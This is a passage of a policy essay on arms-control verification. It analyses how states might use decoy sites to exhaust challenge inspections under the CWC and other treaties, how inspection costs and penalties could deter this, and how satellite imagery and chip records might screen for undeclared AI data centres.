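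Practical obstacles add to the strain. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 states had not designated points of entry for inspection teams, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW also normally limits inspectors to seven years of service, which makes it harder to keep experienced people, although it has begun to rehire some former inspectors.

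Allies could also waste the inspectors' time, much as they could use up quotas under the CFE Treaty. An ally's request to visit a harmless plant would go ahead unless 31 council members called it abusive. Asada recommends that friendly states request inspections of each other to get the unused system started, but concedes that such a request could look irregular. Council members would struggle to tell a helpful request like this from a wasteful one.

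### Learning from past false alarms

The council might get better at recognizing staged sites with practice. It receives a report after every inspection, including an assessment of how far the host cooperated. If three visits to one country each found an empty building with guards at the gate and a chemical tanker parked outside, members could reasonably suspect that the host had staged all three and vote against a fourth request.

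But then the decoys would have protected the host from the next inspection, and the host could put its real plant behind the same guards and tanker. Even if members saw only a one-in-ten chance that the fourth building made nerve agent, a request to look inside would not be frivolous.

The council could instead act against the host. Under Article IX, it must consider whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. Staged alarms aren't on that list, but a host must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. The council could at least argue that a government breaks this duty by repeatedly parking tankers outside empty buildings to attract inspectors, though it would need proof that the tankers had no ordinary purpose.

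A slow campaign would also be hard to recognise. States are elected to the council for two years at a time, so if there were one decoy every other year, many of the governments voting on the latest request would not have been on the council for the first. The council has no past false alarms to learn from either, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

### When an inspection needs permission

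The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which has not entered into force, has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it. Under this authorising vote, abstentions and absences count against the inspection.

| Request | Blocking vote (CWC) | Authorising vote (CTBT) |
|---|---|---|
| Baited by a decoy | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote to stop it | Goes ahead if the evidence persuades 30 of 51 |
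| Malicious | Goes ahead if 11 members don't vote to stop it | Fails unless 30 members support it |
| Justified, against a powerful state | Goes ahead if 11 members don't vote to stop it | Fails if 22 members don't support it |

An authorising vote is clearly better against harassment, since an isolated government could hardly find 30 supporters for a baseless request. It would also stop some poorly made decoys, because members may reject a request just because it is unconvincing. But more convincing decoys attract more votes, so the best would still get through.

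The drawback is that a vote may also block justified requests. A vote on Syria gives some idea of how the CTBT and CWC rules differ in this respect. In late 2023 the OPCW's full membership recommended restricting sales to Syria of chemicals and equipment that could help it make chemical weapons. FDD reports 69 votes in favour, 10 against and 45 abstentions, with another 69 members not voting. If a 51-member council had divided in the same proportions as the 124 governments that voted or abstained, about 28 members would have been in favour, two short of the 30 the CTBT requires to approve an inspection. Counting non-voters lowers the figure to about 18. Under the CWC's rule, opponents would have needed 31 of 41 votes to block an inspection, and the proportions among those 124 governments would have given them about three.

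The 45 abstentions over a country that had used chemical weapons suggest that a powerful state could persuade 22 council members to stay out of a dispute, though governments might vote differently on an inspection than on trade. If a violator expects a justified request to fail half the time, its risk of inspection halves. In the earlier example with 18 visits and 18 suspicious sites, the violator needed 18 decoys to get the same reduction.

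A violator's friends could also use an authorising vote selectively, supporting inspections of decoys and abstaining when the rival names the real plant. The change in their voting might reveal that the plant is real, much as a sudden refusal would under the CFE Treaty, but the inspection still wouldn't take place. Under the CWC, they would need 31 votes to stop the same inspection.

### What the CWC negotiators wanted

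The negotiators in Geneva considered several kinds of inspection before finishing the convention in 1992. In 1984, the United States proposed inspections based on suspicion. In 1989, Britain built on West German ideas and proposed that any state could also request a visit to another's facilities without alleging a violation. According to Asada, developing countries thought this too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors in their factories. The convention therefore gave states no milder way to send inspectors to another state's undeclared site, and each request implied an accusation.

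Asada doesn't record who proposed the blocking vote, but the compromises around it suggest why the negotiators chose one. They made inspections easy to start and gave the host most of its protection at the site, through managed access and negotiations over the area inspectors could enter. The United States also obtained a clause that lets a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches. If each inspection had also needed 30 supporters, hosts would have had further protection before inspectors left The Hague. Greengarden adds that the negotiators softened a draft requirement that states seek clarification before requesting an inspection.

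They also expected states to use the system. Robert Mathews, who helped draft the convention, recalls in Thakur and Haru's book that some people in 1992 expected at least three or four requests a year. A council with that workload might well want to block an occasional absurd request without having to approve every serious one.

Governments kept arguing about the purpose of challenge inspections after the convention took effect. Britain wanted them fairly often, because violators would not fear a tool that nobody used. China saw them as a last resort. India worried about abuse and compared them to entering someone else's house, which should not become casual or repetitive.

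### Why no state has requested one

In July 2025 the OPCW confirmed that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. The voting rule probably doesn't explain this, because a requesting state needs few supporters to keep its request from being blocked.

The OPCW's explanation is that states have preferred other kinds of mission. Negotiators designed challenge inspections for a different political environment, and over the past decade governments have instead asked the OPCW for specially arranged operations in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Some have also sought answers without a mission, as when five European states formally requested clarification from Russia in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

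The United States made very specific accusations against Iran, alleging in 2000 that it had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents and telling a conference in 2003 that it had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents. Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the convention too. An Iranian request for an inspection would have been awkward for the United States. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse inspections that may threaten national security, but the convention gives states no such right, so the United States would have had to admit the inspectors or break the treaty.

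Greengarden expects the council to block retaliatory requests as frivolous. This seems optimistic, because eleven of the 41 members, or 27 percent, can stop the council from blocking a retaliatory request, just as they can for an American one. In the 2023 vote on Syria, 44 percent of the governments that voted either opposed the measure or abstained.

Syria was different because its government had used chemical weapons and victims had posted thousands of videos. A requesting state could have presented plenty of evidence without revealing its intelligence sources. But after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites instead of requesting inspections. They fired 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

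OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017, under a special council decision. They found no listed chemicals in their samples and saw nothing that broke the convention. These were not challenge inspections, and Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first, which did not cover the whole site. Even so, they show that a null result can give critics of an attack a good argument without preventing the attack. Three governments still attacked Barzah, and Greengarden uses the findings to question the choice of target.

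Asada thinks the United States never requested a challenge inspection partly because it feared such a result. If inspectors found nothing, the public might conclude that the suspect was innocent, and Washington would find it harder to justify acting alone. As evidence, Asada cites the Geneva talks, where the United States opposed letting the council rule on whether a violation had occurred.

Governments may have decided against challenge inspections because they feared finding nothing. This is a reasonable inference, but it isn't documented. Neither Asada nor Greengarden quotes a government that gave this reason. The closest statement in Greengarden's article comes from Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, who said that a fruitless OPCW visit to Syria would give Russia ammunition to discredit the organisation. She was talking about investigations of chemical attacks, which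 follow a separate procedure. The evidence that governments fear retaliation or exposing intelligence sources also consists largely of inferences by outside experts.

Whatever first held governments back, the long disuse of challenge inspections has probably made them harder to request. Bertha argues that the first one will now attract enormous attention, so an inconclusive result would do more damage than it would have in the 1990s.

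Inspectors did have more to find in Syria. By October 2024 Syria had amended its original declaration 20 times, and 26 issues remained unresolved, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation. SNHR also says that munitions, chemical weapons ingredients and production equipment turned up in May 2026 at sites Bashar al-Assad's government had never disclosed. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By September the country's new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

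A challenge inspection might have exposed some of this years earlier, but only if the requesting state had named the right place. The OPCW (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Assad government's own chemical weapons experts provided the information about at least one undeclared site.

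## Who should pay for an inspection that finds nothing?

If a council can't refuse an inspection request prompted by a decoy, a treaty can still try to make decoys expensive by charging someone for the wasted inspection. Existing treaties already divide inspection costs, but the division almost never depends on what the inspectors find, and the sums are small compared with what a hidden weapons programme is worth to a government.

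### Who pays now

Under the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, the inspecting state pays for its team's travel to the point of entry and back. The host provides meals, lodging, transport and medical care, and fuels and services the team's aircraft. It may also have to supply off-road vehicles and a helicopter. A team may stay 48 hours for its first inspection and 36 for each further one, up to ten days in total, so it can make six inspections in one trip. If one of the six is a decoy, the inspecting state loses an inspection but very little money.

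New START divided the costs in much the same way. Teams flew in on their own government's aircraft or on commercial flights, and the host paid for food, lodging and transport inside the country. But according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the inspecting side paid for the services its aircraft needed at the airport, which the host is responsible for under the CFE Treaty.

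The CWC funds inspections collectively. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the host to provide interpreters, transport, lodging and meals, and the OPCW to reimburse it. The OPCW also pays for fuel and servicing if it uses its own or chartered aircraft, and the host may not charge landing fees. Member states fund the OPCW on a scale adapted from the United Nations', so a state that requests an inspection pays no more than its usual share.

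| Cost | CFE Treaty | New START | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the host country | Inspecting state | Inspecting state | OPCW |
| Fuel and servicing for the team's aircraft | Host | Inspecting state | OPCW |
| Meals, lodging and local transport | Host | Host | OPCW |

The CWC's repayments cover what the inspectors use but exclude the inspected plant's own losses. In the United States, the *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, require an inspected company to report its total costs within 90 days. The agency suggests listing staff time (including lawyers' time), the cost of producing records, and any shutdown of production. The rules have no provision for repaying these costs, so a private company may bear much of the cost of an inspection requested because one government suspected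 another.

### Charging for abuse

Under Article IX of the CWC, a state risks a special charge only if it abuses its right to request an inspection. The Executive Council must then examine whether the state should bear "any of the financial implications". That phrase might cover only the OPCW's travel bill, or it might also include the host's lost production.

According to Tucker, the council needs a two-thirds majority to find that a request was abusive. If that means two-thirds of all 41 members, it needs 28 votes, three fewer than it takes to block an inspection beforehand. The council also has the inspectors' report by then, so it should find it easier to penalise a malicious request than to block one, though nobody has tested this.

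The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has a longer list of penalties. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to penalize the requesting state. It can make that state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or bar it from the council for a time. These penalties don't apply when a request merely falls short of the 30 votes it needs, or when an inspection requested in good faith finds nothing.

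The end of Tucker's invented case is a good argument against going further and charging the requesting state whenever inspectors find nothing. The inspectors leave with some questions unresolved but no proof of chemical weapons. The host's deputy foreign minister then calls the inspection frivolous and abusive, and demands that the United States pay his government's expenses and the plant's lost profits, plus punitive damages for the bad publicity.

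But the host had sent home all of the plant's roughly 600 workers except the manager. It let the inspectors into only five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms and refused to let them sample drums of what looked like chemical waste. So the host caused much of the lost production and helped ensure that the inspectors found nothing. The workshop's experts thought a real violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a room full of chemical munitions, because a refusal does less political damage than getting caught. A rule that charged for every visit that found nothing would reward a violator for hiding evidence well.

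### When the money runs out first

Without a quota, the OPCW can still run out of money and staff. In Tucker's case, sending 30 inspectors forces cuts in routine visits because the OPCW is short of money. Most of its 200 inspectors are idle, since it can't afford to send them on the routine inspections it had planned. The only separate account it can draw on covers the analysis of samples.

In staff time, a decoy inspection every few months would be no more than a nuisance. The host may wait 108 hours before letting the team inside the site's perimeter, and the inspection then lasts up to 84 hours. Four inspectors arrive first and 26 follow a day later, for a total of a little over 210 inspector-days in the country. The OPCW now has about 100 inspectors, by Bertha's estimate, so one such inspection would take about two days of the whole inspectorate's time. If all 30 also worked on the report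 for the full 20 days allowed for the draft, the total would be about eight days.

Money looks tighter. The OPCW's budget for 2020 was about €71 million, according to Wikipedia's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Its members adopted the budget for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025) under "zero nominal growth", meaning that the total does not rise even to keep up with inflation. The plan for 2026 was 210 routine inspections of the chemical industry instead of the usual 241, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the other members. The plan therefore cut routine inspections by 13 percent in a period with no challenge inspections.

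The cut may have been partly a choice. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council, argued that 241 inspections would still fit within zero nominal growth. Either way, routine visits are easy to cut when money is short, and a violator hiding work inside a declared plant would benefit.

A separate fund for challenge inspections would protect the routine ones. The OPCW's proposed budget included a similar fund, the Syria Special Fund, for the first time, according to the Republic of Korea's *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The first few million euros need not be hard to find, since the OPCW (2024) reported a cash surplus of €6.9 million for 2022, nearly a tenth of its 2020 budget. But a fund that can pay for four challenge inspections a year works much like a quota of four. A violator could try to drain it with decoys,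 so members would need a way to refill it quickly.

The nuclear test ban treaty sets no yearly quota, but it has another limit that decoys could exploit. No state has to accept two inspections at once, and a single inspection may last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. A country that staged a suspicious explosion could therefore keep inspectors away from a second site for more than four months. The treaty partly addresses this by requiring inspectors to send a progress report within 25 days, after which a majority of the council can end the inspection. If it continues, the inspectors can later recommend ending it. A decoy that inspectors soon recognized would then block other inspections for about a month.

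### When is a decoy worth building?

Whether a charge deters decoys depends on what a decoy is worth to the violator. Let G be the gain from concealment, meaning the fall in the chance of detection that one more decoy brings, multiplied by the value of staying undetected. Let D be the cost of the decoy and C the cost of an inspection. The other symbols are:

- a, the number of extra inspections that the decoy brings to the country
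- s, the violator's share of a common fund
- p, the chance that inspectors visit the decoy and someone proves that the host staged it
- F, the charge for proven staging

| Who pays | A decoy is worth building if |
|---|---|
| Requesting state | G > D |
| Inspected state | G > D + a × C |
| Shared fund | G > D + a × s × C |
| Inspected state, but only for proven staging | G > D + p × F |

Only the last row includes the chance that staging is discovered, because the charges under the other rules are the same whether or not the host staged the site.

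Some invented numbers illustrate the size of these terms. A rival suspects three sites, one of which hides a weapons plant, and is allowed three inspections a year, so it is certain to find the plant. If the violator adds one decoy, the rival can inspect only three of the four sites, and its chance of finding the plant falls to 75 percent. If staying hidden for the year is worth €100 million to the violator, G is €25 million. The decoy costs €2 million and each inspection costs €500,000.

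**If the requesting state pays**, the violator spends €2 million to gain €25 million and owes nothing more. If a poor rival gives up one of its three visits to save money, it has two visits for four sites, and its chance of finding the plant drops to 50 percent. The fee then helps the violator as much as the decoy did. Poor states would be affected most. The OPCW decided that buying or chartering aircraft for its inspectors would cost too much, so a small country worried about its neighbour could hardly pay for a large inspection alone. The fee would do little to discourage a rich state, even one that wanted to harass a rival.

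**If the inspected state pays**, the charge doesn't penalize successful decoys, because the host pays extra only when a decoy fails to displace a visit. A rival that always uses its three visits will make three with or without the decoy, so the host's bill stays the same and a is zero in the formula. The United States and Russia used all 18 of their New START inspections for years, so making the host pay for everything would have added nothing to the cost of a decoy. If the rival can instead make a fourth visit, the host pays another €500,000, but the rival then visits all four sites and finds the plant.

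Making the host pay for each inspection has one advantage when inspectors are short of money rather than visits, because the host then cannot drain their budget. In Tucker's case, the OPCW could have carried on with its routine inspections. But the rule would let a hostile government run up bills for an innocent country, and a poor host might be unable to pay.

**A shared fund** deters decoys even less, because a violator that contributes 1 percent of the budget would pay €5,000 towards an extra inspection. But the fund lets a poor state request an inspection without worrying about the bill, which is a good reason to keep it.

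**A charge for proven staging** is the only one of these rules aimed at decoys. In the example, inspectors have a 75 percent chance of visiting the decoy. If they can then prove staging one time in five, p is 15 percent. A host charged for the wasted inspection would pay an average of €75,000, compared with a net gain of €23 million from the decoy. To make the decoy unprofitable, the charge would have to exceed €153 million, more than twice the OPCW's budget for 2020.

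A charge of a few million euros could still discourage decoys that protect something minor. If staying hidden were worth only €10 million, G would be €2.5 million, and a charge of about €3.3 million would be enough. Any plausible inspection fee would be far too small to discourage decoys that protect a serious weapons programme.

Tying the charge to a country's wealth would make it fairer, and the existing scale for OPCW contributions could be used to do this. At the 2020 budget, a charge equal to ten years' contributions would be about €7 million for a state that pays 1 percent of the total and €142 million for one that pays 20 percent. Governments may balk at a rule that lets a divided council charge them that much.

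### Proving that a site was staged

The charge could be lower if inspectors could prove staging more often. In the example, €38 million would be enough if they could prove it four times in five instead of one in five. But the council would have to judge what a government intended, and an empty hall with guards might just be a factory whose owner ran out of money.

A treaty could avoid the question of intent by charging states for false statements. The CWC gives a state ten days to answer another's request for clarification, and the test ban treaty gives it 48 hours. Suppose a host replies that a building is a fertiliser plant, and inspectors find empty tanks and pipes that lead nowhere. The council could charge the host for a false answer without deciding why it gave one.

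A careful violator could get around this rule by truthfully saying that the building is an empty warehouse, knowing that its rival won't believe it and will waste a visit. The rule would catch elaborate decoys better than simple ones, although simple ones are also less likely to look like a weapons plant.

Nonfinancial penalties may hurt a rich government more than financial ones. The test ban treaty's council can suspend an abusive state's right to request inspections, and a new treaty could apply the same penalty to hosts that stage violations. But the suspended state could then no longer request inspections of its rivals, one of which might be cheating.

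### Giving the visit back

Where visits are scarcer than money, the most useful compensation for a wasted visit is another visit. Existing treaties return a visit to the quota when something has prevented or interrupted it, but not when it found nothing. For example, New START returned a visit when transport ran late, and a refused CFE challenge uses up no quota.

Returning every null visit to the quota would stop decoys from using it up. In the example, the rival would keep going until it had visited all four sites, and the violator would gain nothing from the decoy. But every visit to a country that obeys the treaty finds nothing, so its quota would never run down, and a hostile neighbour could send inspectors all year. Counting each null visit as half a visit would double an honest country's quota from three to six, which negotiators could do directly by writing six into the treaty.

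A limit on simultaneous inspections wouldn't protect the host much either. The CFE protocol doesn't require most countries to accept more than two teams at a time. If inspections that found nothing didn't count against the quota, two teams each making six inspections every ten days could carry out more than 400 a year. A country with 200 objects of verification now has to accept 30 a year.

The rules avoid this problem if they return a visit only when someone proves staging, because an honest host's quota then stays at three. A returned visit also costs the violator more than a fine of ordinary size would. In the example, the rival misses the plant 25 percent of the time, when its three visits go to the decoy and the two innocent sites. If it can prove staging in one in five of those cases, it uses the returned visit on the one site left and finds the plant. This raises its chance of success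 from 75 to 80 percent and costs the violator €5 million on average. A fine would have to be about €33 million to have the same average cost.

| Chance of proving staging at a visited decoy | Charge needed without a returned visit | Charge needed with a returned visit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €153 million | €120 million |
| 80% | €38 million | €5 million |

In the example, good evidence and a returned visit reduce the necessary charge to €5 million, less than ten years' contributions from a state that pays 1 percent of the OPCW's budget. This result depends on the invented numbers. If there were many decoys, one extra visit would help much less. A treaty could then return two or three visits for each proven decoy, up to a limit fixed in advance so that the host still knows the most visits it might have to accept.

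The council would also have to decide quickly. Returning a visit wasted in November does little good if the decision comes in February, after the quota has renewed. The treaty could let returned visits carry over into the next year, or it could let the inspecting state make a replacement visit while the council is still deciding and deduct that visit from the next year's quota if the council finds no staging.

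A treaty could also give the requesting state its visit back when the host kept inspectors from seeing enough. Under the CWC, inspectors already report how much access and cooperation the host gave them, so the council wouldn't need to prove intent. In Tucker's case, the closed laboratory rooms and untested drums would probably have been enough to justify returning the visit. But a host with legitimate secrets could then face a second inspection for using managed access as the treaty allows. To limit this risk, the treaty could return the visit only if the host had also failed to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question.

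## How much can remote sensing settle before anyone travels?

A returned visit makes up for a decoy after it has worked. Screening tries to expose the decoy earlier, with evidence that costs less than a visit. A treaty that relies on screening escalates in steps:

1. Governments watch from a distance, with satellites and other sensors.
2. A government that suspects something asks the other side to explain it.
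3. Inspectors travel to the site but stay at its perimeter.
4. They go inside under managed access.

Each step should rule out some false alarms, so fewer sites need the next step. But each step takes time, and from the second one onwards the host knows that someone is suspicious.

### The clock under the CWC

The CWC has no sensor network of its own, so its rules begin with the question. Article IX gives the host ten days to answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy the other state and it requests a challenge inspection, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the pace from there. The host learns which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they land. It may reject the boundary that the requesting state has drawn around the site and propose a wider one, and the two sides then negotiate, first at the airport and later at the site. If the host uses all the time it has, the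 schedule looks like this:

| Step | Time allowed | Total since the question |
|---|---|---|
| Host answers the question | 10 days | 10 days |
| Notice before the team lands | 12 hours or more | 10.5 days |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours | 12 days |
| Talks about the boundary and access | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Inspection inside | 84 hours | 18.5 days |

So inspectors get inside about 15 days after the requesting state asks its question. If it skips the question, they get inside about five days after the host learns the location. These totals exclude the time needed to prepare the request and assemble a team.

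The longest delays are at undeclared sites. The host has far less time at most declared facilities, where it must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

While they wait outside, the inspectors log and photograph vehicles leaving the site and may inspect them, though not private cars or the people in them. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip 50 metres wide around the boundary. Once inside, they should start with the least intrusive methods and move to others only if necessary.

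### From a tremor to a team of inspectors

The nuclear test ban treaty adds a shared sensor network that collects evidence before any inspection. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes its four technologies: seismic stations for tremors, underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and samplers for radioactive particles and gases. The United States also has its own monitoring system, whose capabilities are classified. All parties can use the network's data to support a suspicion, which helps small states that have no satellites and large states that don't want to reveal what theirs detected.

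A state asked about a suspicious event has 48 hours to explain it. If another state requests an inspection, the council must vote within 96 hours, and an approved team should arrive within six days of the request. For the first 25 days, the inspectors use less intrusive methods, such as flying over the area, measuring radiation and listening for aftershocks. If the council lets them continue, they can use ground-penetrating radar and other tools for surveying below the surface. Drilling needs separate approval.

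Physics Today's *The search for an underground nuclear test* (2015) describes a five-week practice inspection run by the treaty's organisation. In the scenario, the monitoring network picked up an ambiguous tremor in the invented country of Maridia, and neighbouring Alluvia asked for an inspection. Dozens of experts then went looking for better evidence. Gordon Macleod, who led the scenario-writing team, told Physics World that "the really hard part would be proving no test had taken place." Even an on-site inspection, then, may not completely clear an innocent host.

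### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a state has 20 visits and a list of 100 suspicious sites, two of which are real. Before sending anyone, it screens all 100 using remote evidence. The screen keeps 90 percent of the real sites and 20 percent of the others. On average, that leaves 1.8 real sites and 19.6 others, or about 21 in total, so 20 visits cover nearly all of them.

Now suppose many of the other 98 sites are good decoys, so that 80 percent of the 98 pass. About 80 sites remain, and 20 visits cover only a quarter of them.

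| Screen | Sites left to visit | Chance that 20 random visits find a real site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 36% |
| Passes 20% of the rest | about 21 | 96% |
| Passes 80% of the rest | about 80 | 40% |

Against such decoys, the screen is barely better than choosing sites at random, but the violator needs many of them. If innocent sites still pass 20 percent of the time, and decoys pass as often as real sites do, 84 of the 98 sites have to be decoys. Making that many look real to an analyst who is trying to tell them apart is much harder than building 84 empty sheds.

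The best screen depends on the quota. Suppose the state requires stronger evidence, so that only 60 percent of real sites and 5 percent of the others pass, leaving about six sites. With 20 visits, the stricter screen lowers the chance of finding a real site from 96 percent to 84, because 16 percent of the time it rejects both real sites. With only six visits, it raises the chance from 46 percent to 78. A small quota therefore pushes states to ignore weak leads, some of which point to real sites.

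Adding a different kind of evidence can help more than setting a stricter standard for the same kind. Suppose 80 percent of the false sites look convincing in photographs, but only 20 percent of those also pass an unrelated check, such as whether anyone delivered the right equipment there. If real sites pass each check 90 percent of the time, about 17 sites are left and 20 visits are enough again. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which they probably aren't if both checks rely on the same satellite company's pictures.

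Perimeter checks can also stretch a quota if the treaty counts each one as less than a full visit. Suppose a check from outside the fence counts as a quarter of a visit and is as accurate as the original screen was without decoys. With a quota of 20 visits, the state could then check about 43 of the 80 listed sites from outside and enter the nine or so that still looked suspicious. It would cover a little over half of the list instead of a quarter. No existing treaty counts visits in quarters, and the inspectors would still have to travel to each site they checked, so this would do more to protect the host's privacy than to save the inspectors money.

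An inspecting state should also use one or two visits on sites that remote sensing did not flag as suspicious. Otherwise, a violator whose plant looked innocent would face no risk of inspection.

A year after the paper on announcing the odds of a visit, *The inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1967) examined how the inspector's game depends on a system of detectors. Detectors matter a great deal when the odds are announced, because each event that enters the draw may use up a visit. With 40 events and three visits, the draw has an 85 percent chance of using up all three before the last event. If detectors let only eight events into the draw, and never dismiss a real violation, the chance falls to about 38 percent. If decoys keep 32 of the 40 in the draw, it is still 82 percent.

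### What outsiders can learn about a data centre

No AI agreement with on-site inspections is in force, so nobody has measured how well remote sensing works against a government that is hiding a data centre. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who look for commercial sites, whose owners usually want customers to know about them.

*Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. No feature is conclusive by itself.

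The best measured result for detecting data centres in satellite images comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the test to estimate the capacity below which detection becomes unreliable. Clymer's software recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Cooling explains much of the difference in detection. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling equipment that is unusual on so small a building, while a 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel.

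Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure comes from this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The usefulness of screening also depends on how many ordinary buildings are wrongly flagged, as well as on the hit rate, and even a small rate of false alarms could produce a very long list. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 buildings in a country with a million large ones, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms even without decoys.

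The detection limit is high compared with the size of the clusters some proposals would control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, by Koopmanschap and Barten's reading. The smallest site that Clymer's test reliably detected was about 600 times larger. The draft would also forbid training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed would pass that threshold in about a month. Satellites could therefore screen for only the largest violations of such a treaty.

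Satellite pictures are better at following a site than at finding it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. The company said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. After complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

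Both cases demonstrate screening, since outsiders tested a statement without going inside. Screening could also test a government's answer to a clarification request. If the host says a building is a half-finished warehouse, a year of old pictures may show whether it was built like one. But in both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation's author considers pictures poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, or to tracking what a finished one does. Cost is part of the problem with searching, since commercial pictures run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering an area the size of France once would cost about $8 million and would miss any building that went up the next year.

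Epoch AI's experience also shows how much searchers depend on leads. It usually starts with company announcements, news reports or databases and turns to imagery afterwards. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that it had covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the total at 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing power. Most of the missing capacity is presumably legal and not yet in the database. Declarations are therefore essential to screening under an AI agreement. Without them, every unfamiliar data centre would be suspect, and a violator's would be hard to distinguish from the many legal ones.

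Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size fairly well. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use. In the cases it could check against other evidence, the estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch AI had tuned its model on the same data, so those figures slightly overstate its accuracy, and the method doesn't work for the few designs that show little cooling equipment from above. Still, the estimates are accurate enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 20-megawatt one, which would help a government decide which suspicions justify an inspection.

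### Heat, power and chips

Heat might show whether a data centre is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal satellite image, at 3.5 metres per pixel, of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, which it says shows activity in the cooling systems and substations (SatVu 2025). SatVu sells such images, so its description is also an advertisement. But heat is a natural way to detect an empty hall with a row of cooling units outside, because a building that gives off almost no heat is not running thousands of chips at that moment.

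The data centre at Rockdale mines bitcoin, so a warm building is not necessarily doing AI work. Electricity records are ambiguous in the same way. AI data centres draw a lot of power steadily day and night, but so do other data centres, refrigerated stores and bitcoin mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Such sites cause innocent false alarms, like the earthquakes in the test-ban talks, so a violator in a country with many of them has less need of decoys. Registering the mines and checking each of them once would remove most of these false alarms, which would make decoys more useful to the violator.

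Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered whether a state could train a leading model on the seabed with computers equivalent to 100,000 H100s. They judge that heat would rarely reveal a working cluster outside shallow, calm water, and that sound would do only slightly better. Satellite images would help most during construction and maintenance. Building such a site takes shipyard skills similar to those for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can design and build, and outsiders can track most of the roughly 60 cable-laying ships in the world. Teague and colleagues think such a site unlikely anyway, because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. Here too, construction is easier to see than operation, so a government that watches continuously for years has an advantage over one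 that starts looking when it becomes suspicious.

Chip records don't depend on what a building looks like. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. The draft treaty would require them to hand over their sales records for the past few years, and international inspectors would check samples. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to find and that a state could divide a training run among many smaller ones.

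Chip records would be especially useful against decoys, because an empty hall contains no chips. If a country has bought 500,000 chips and inspectors have counted all 500,000 at declared sites, its rival can skip most of the suspicious halls, however convincing they look from above. But the records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78 percent of the leading AI chips made so far (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000, although nothing suggests that anyone has assembled one. Sales records also identify the buyer but not the building where the chips are kept, so they can show that chips are missing without showing which hall to visit.

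*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks satellite images among the weaker supplements to other methods. The paper's main methods include security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use inside the building. All of these could report from declared sites without a visit each time, but many don't exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could point to undeclared sites. How much they would find depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

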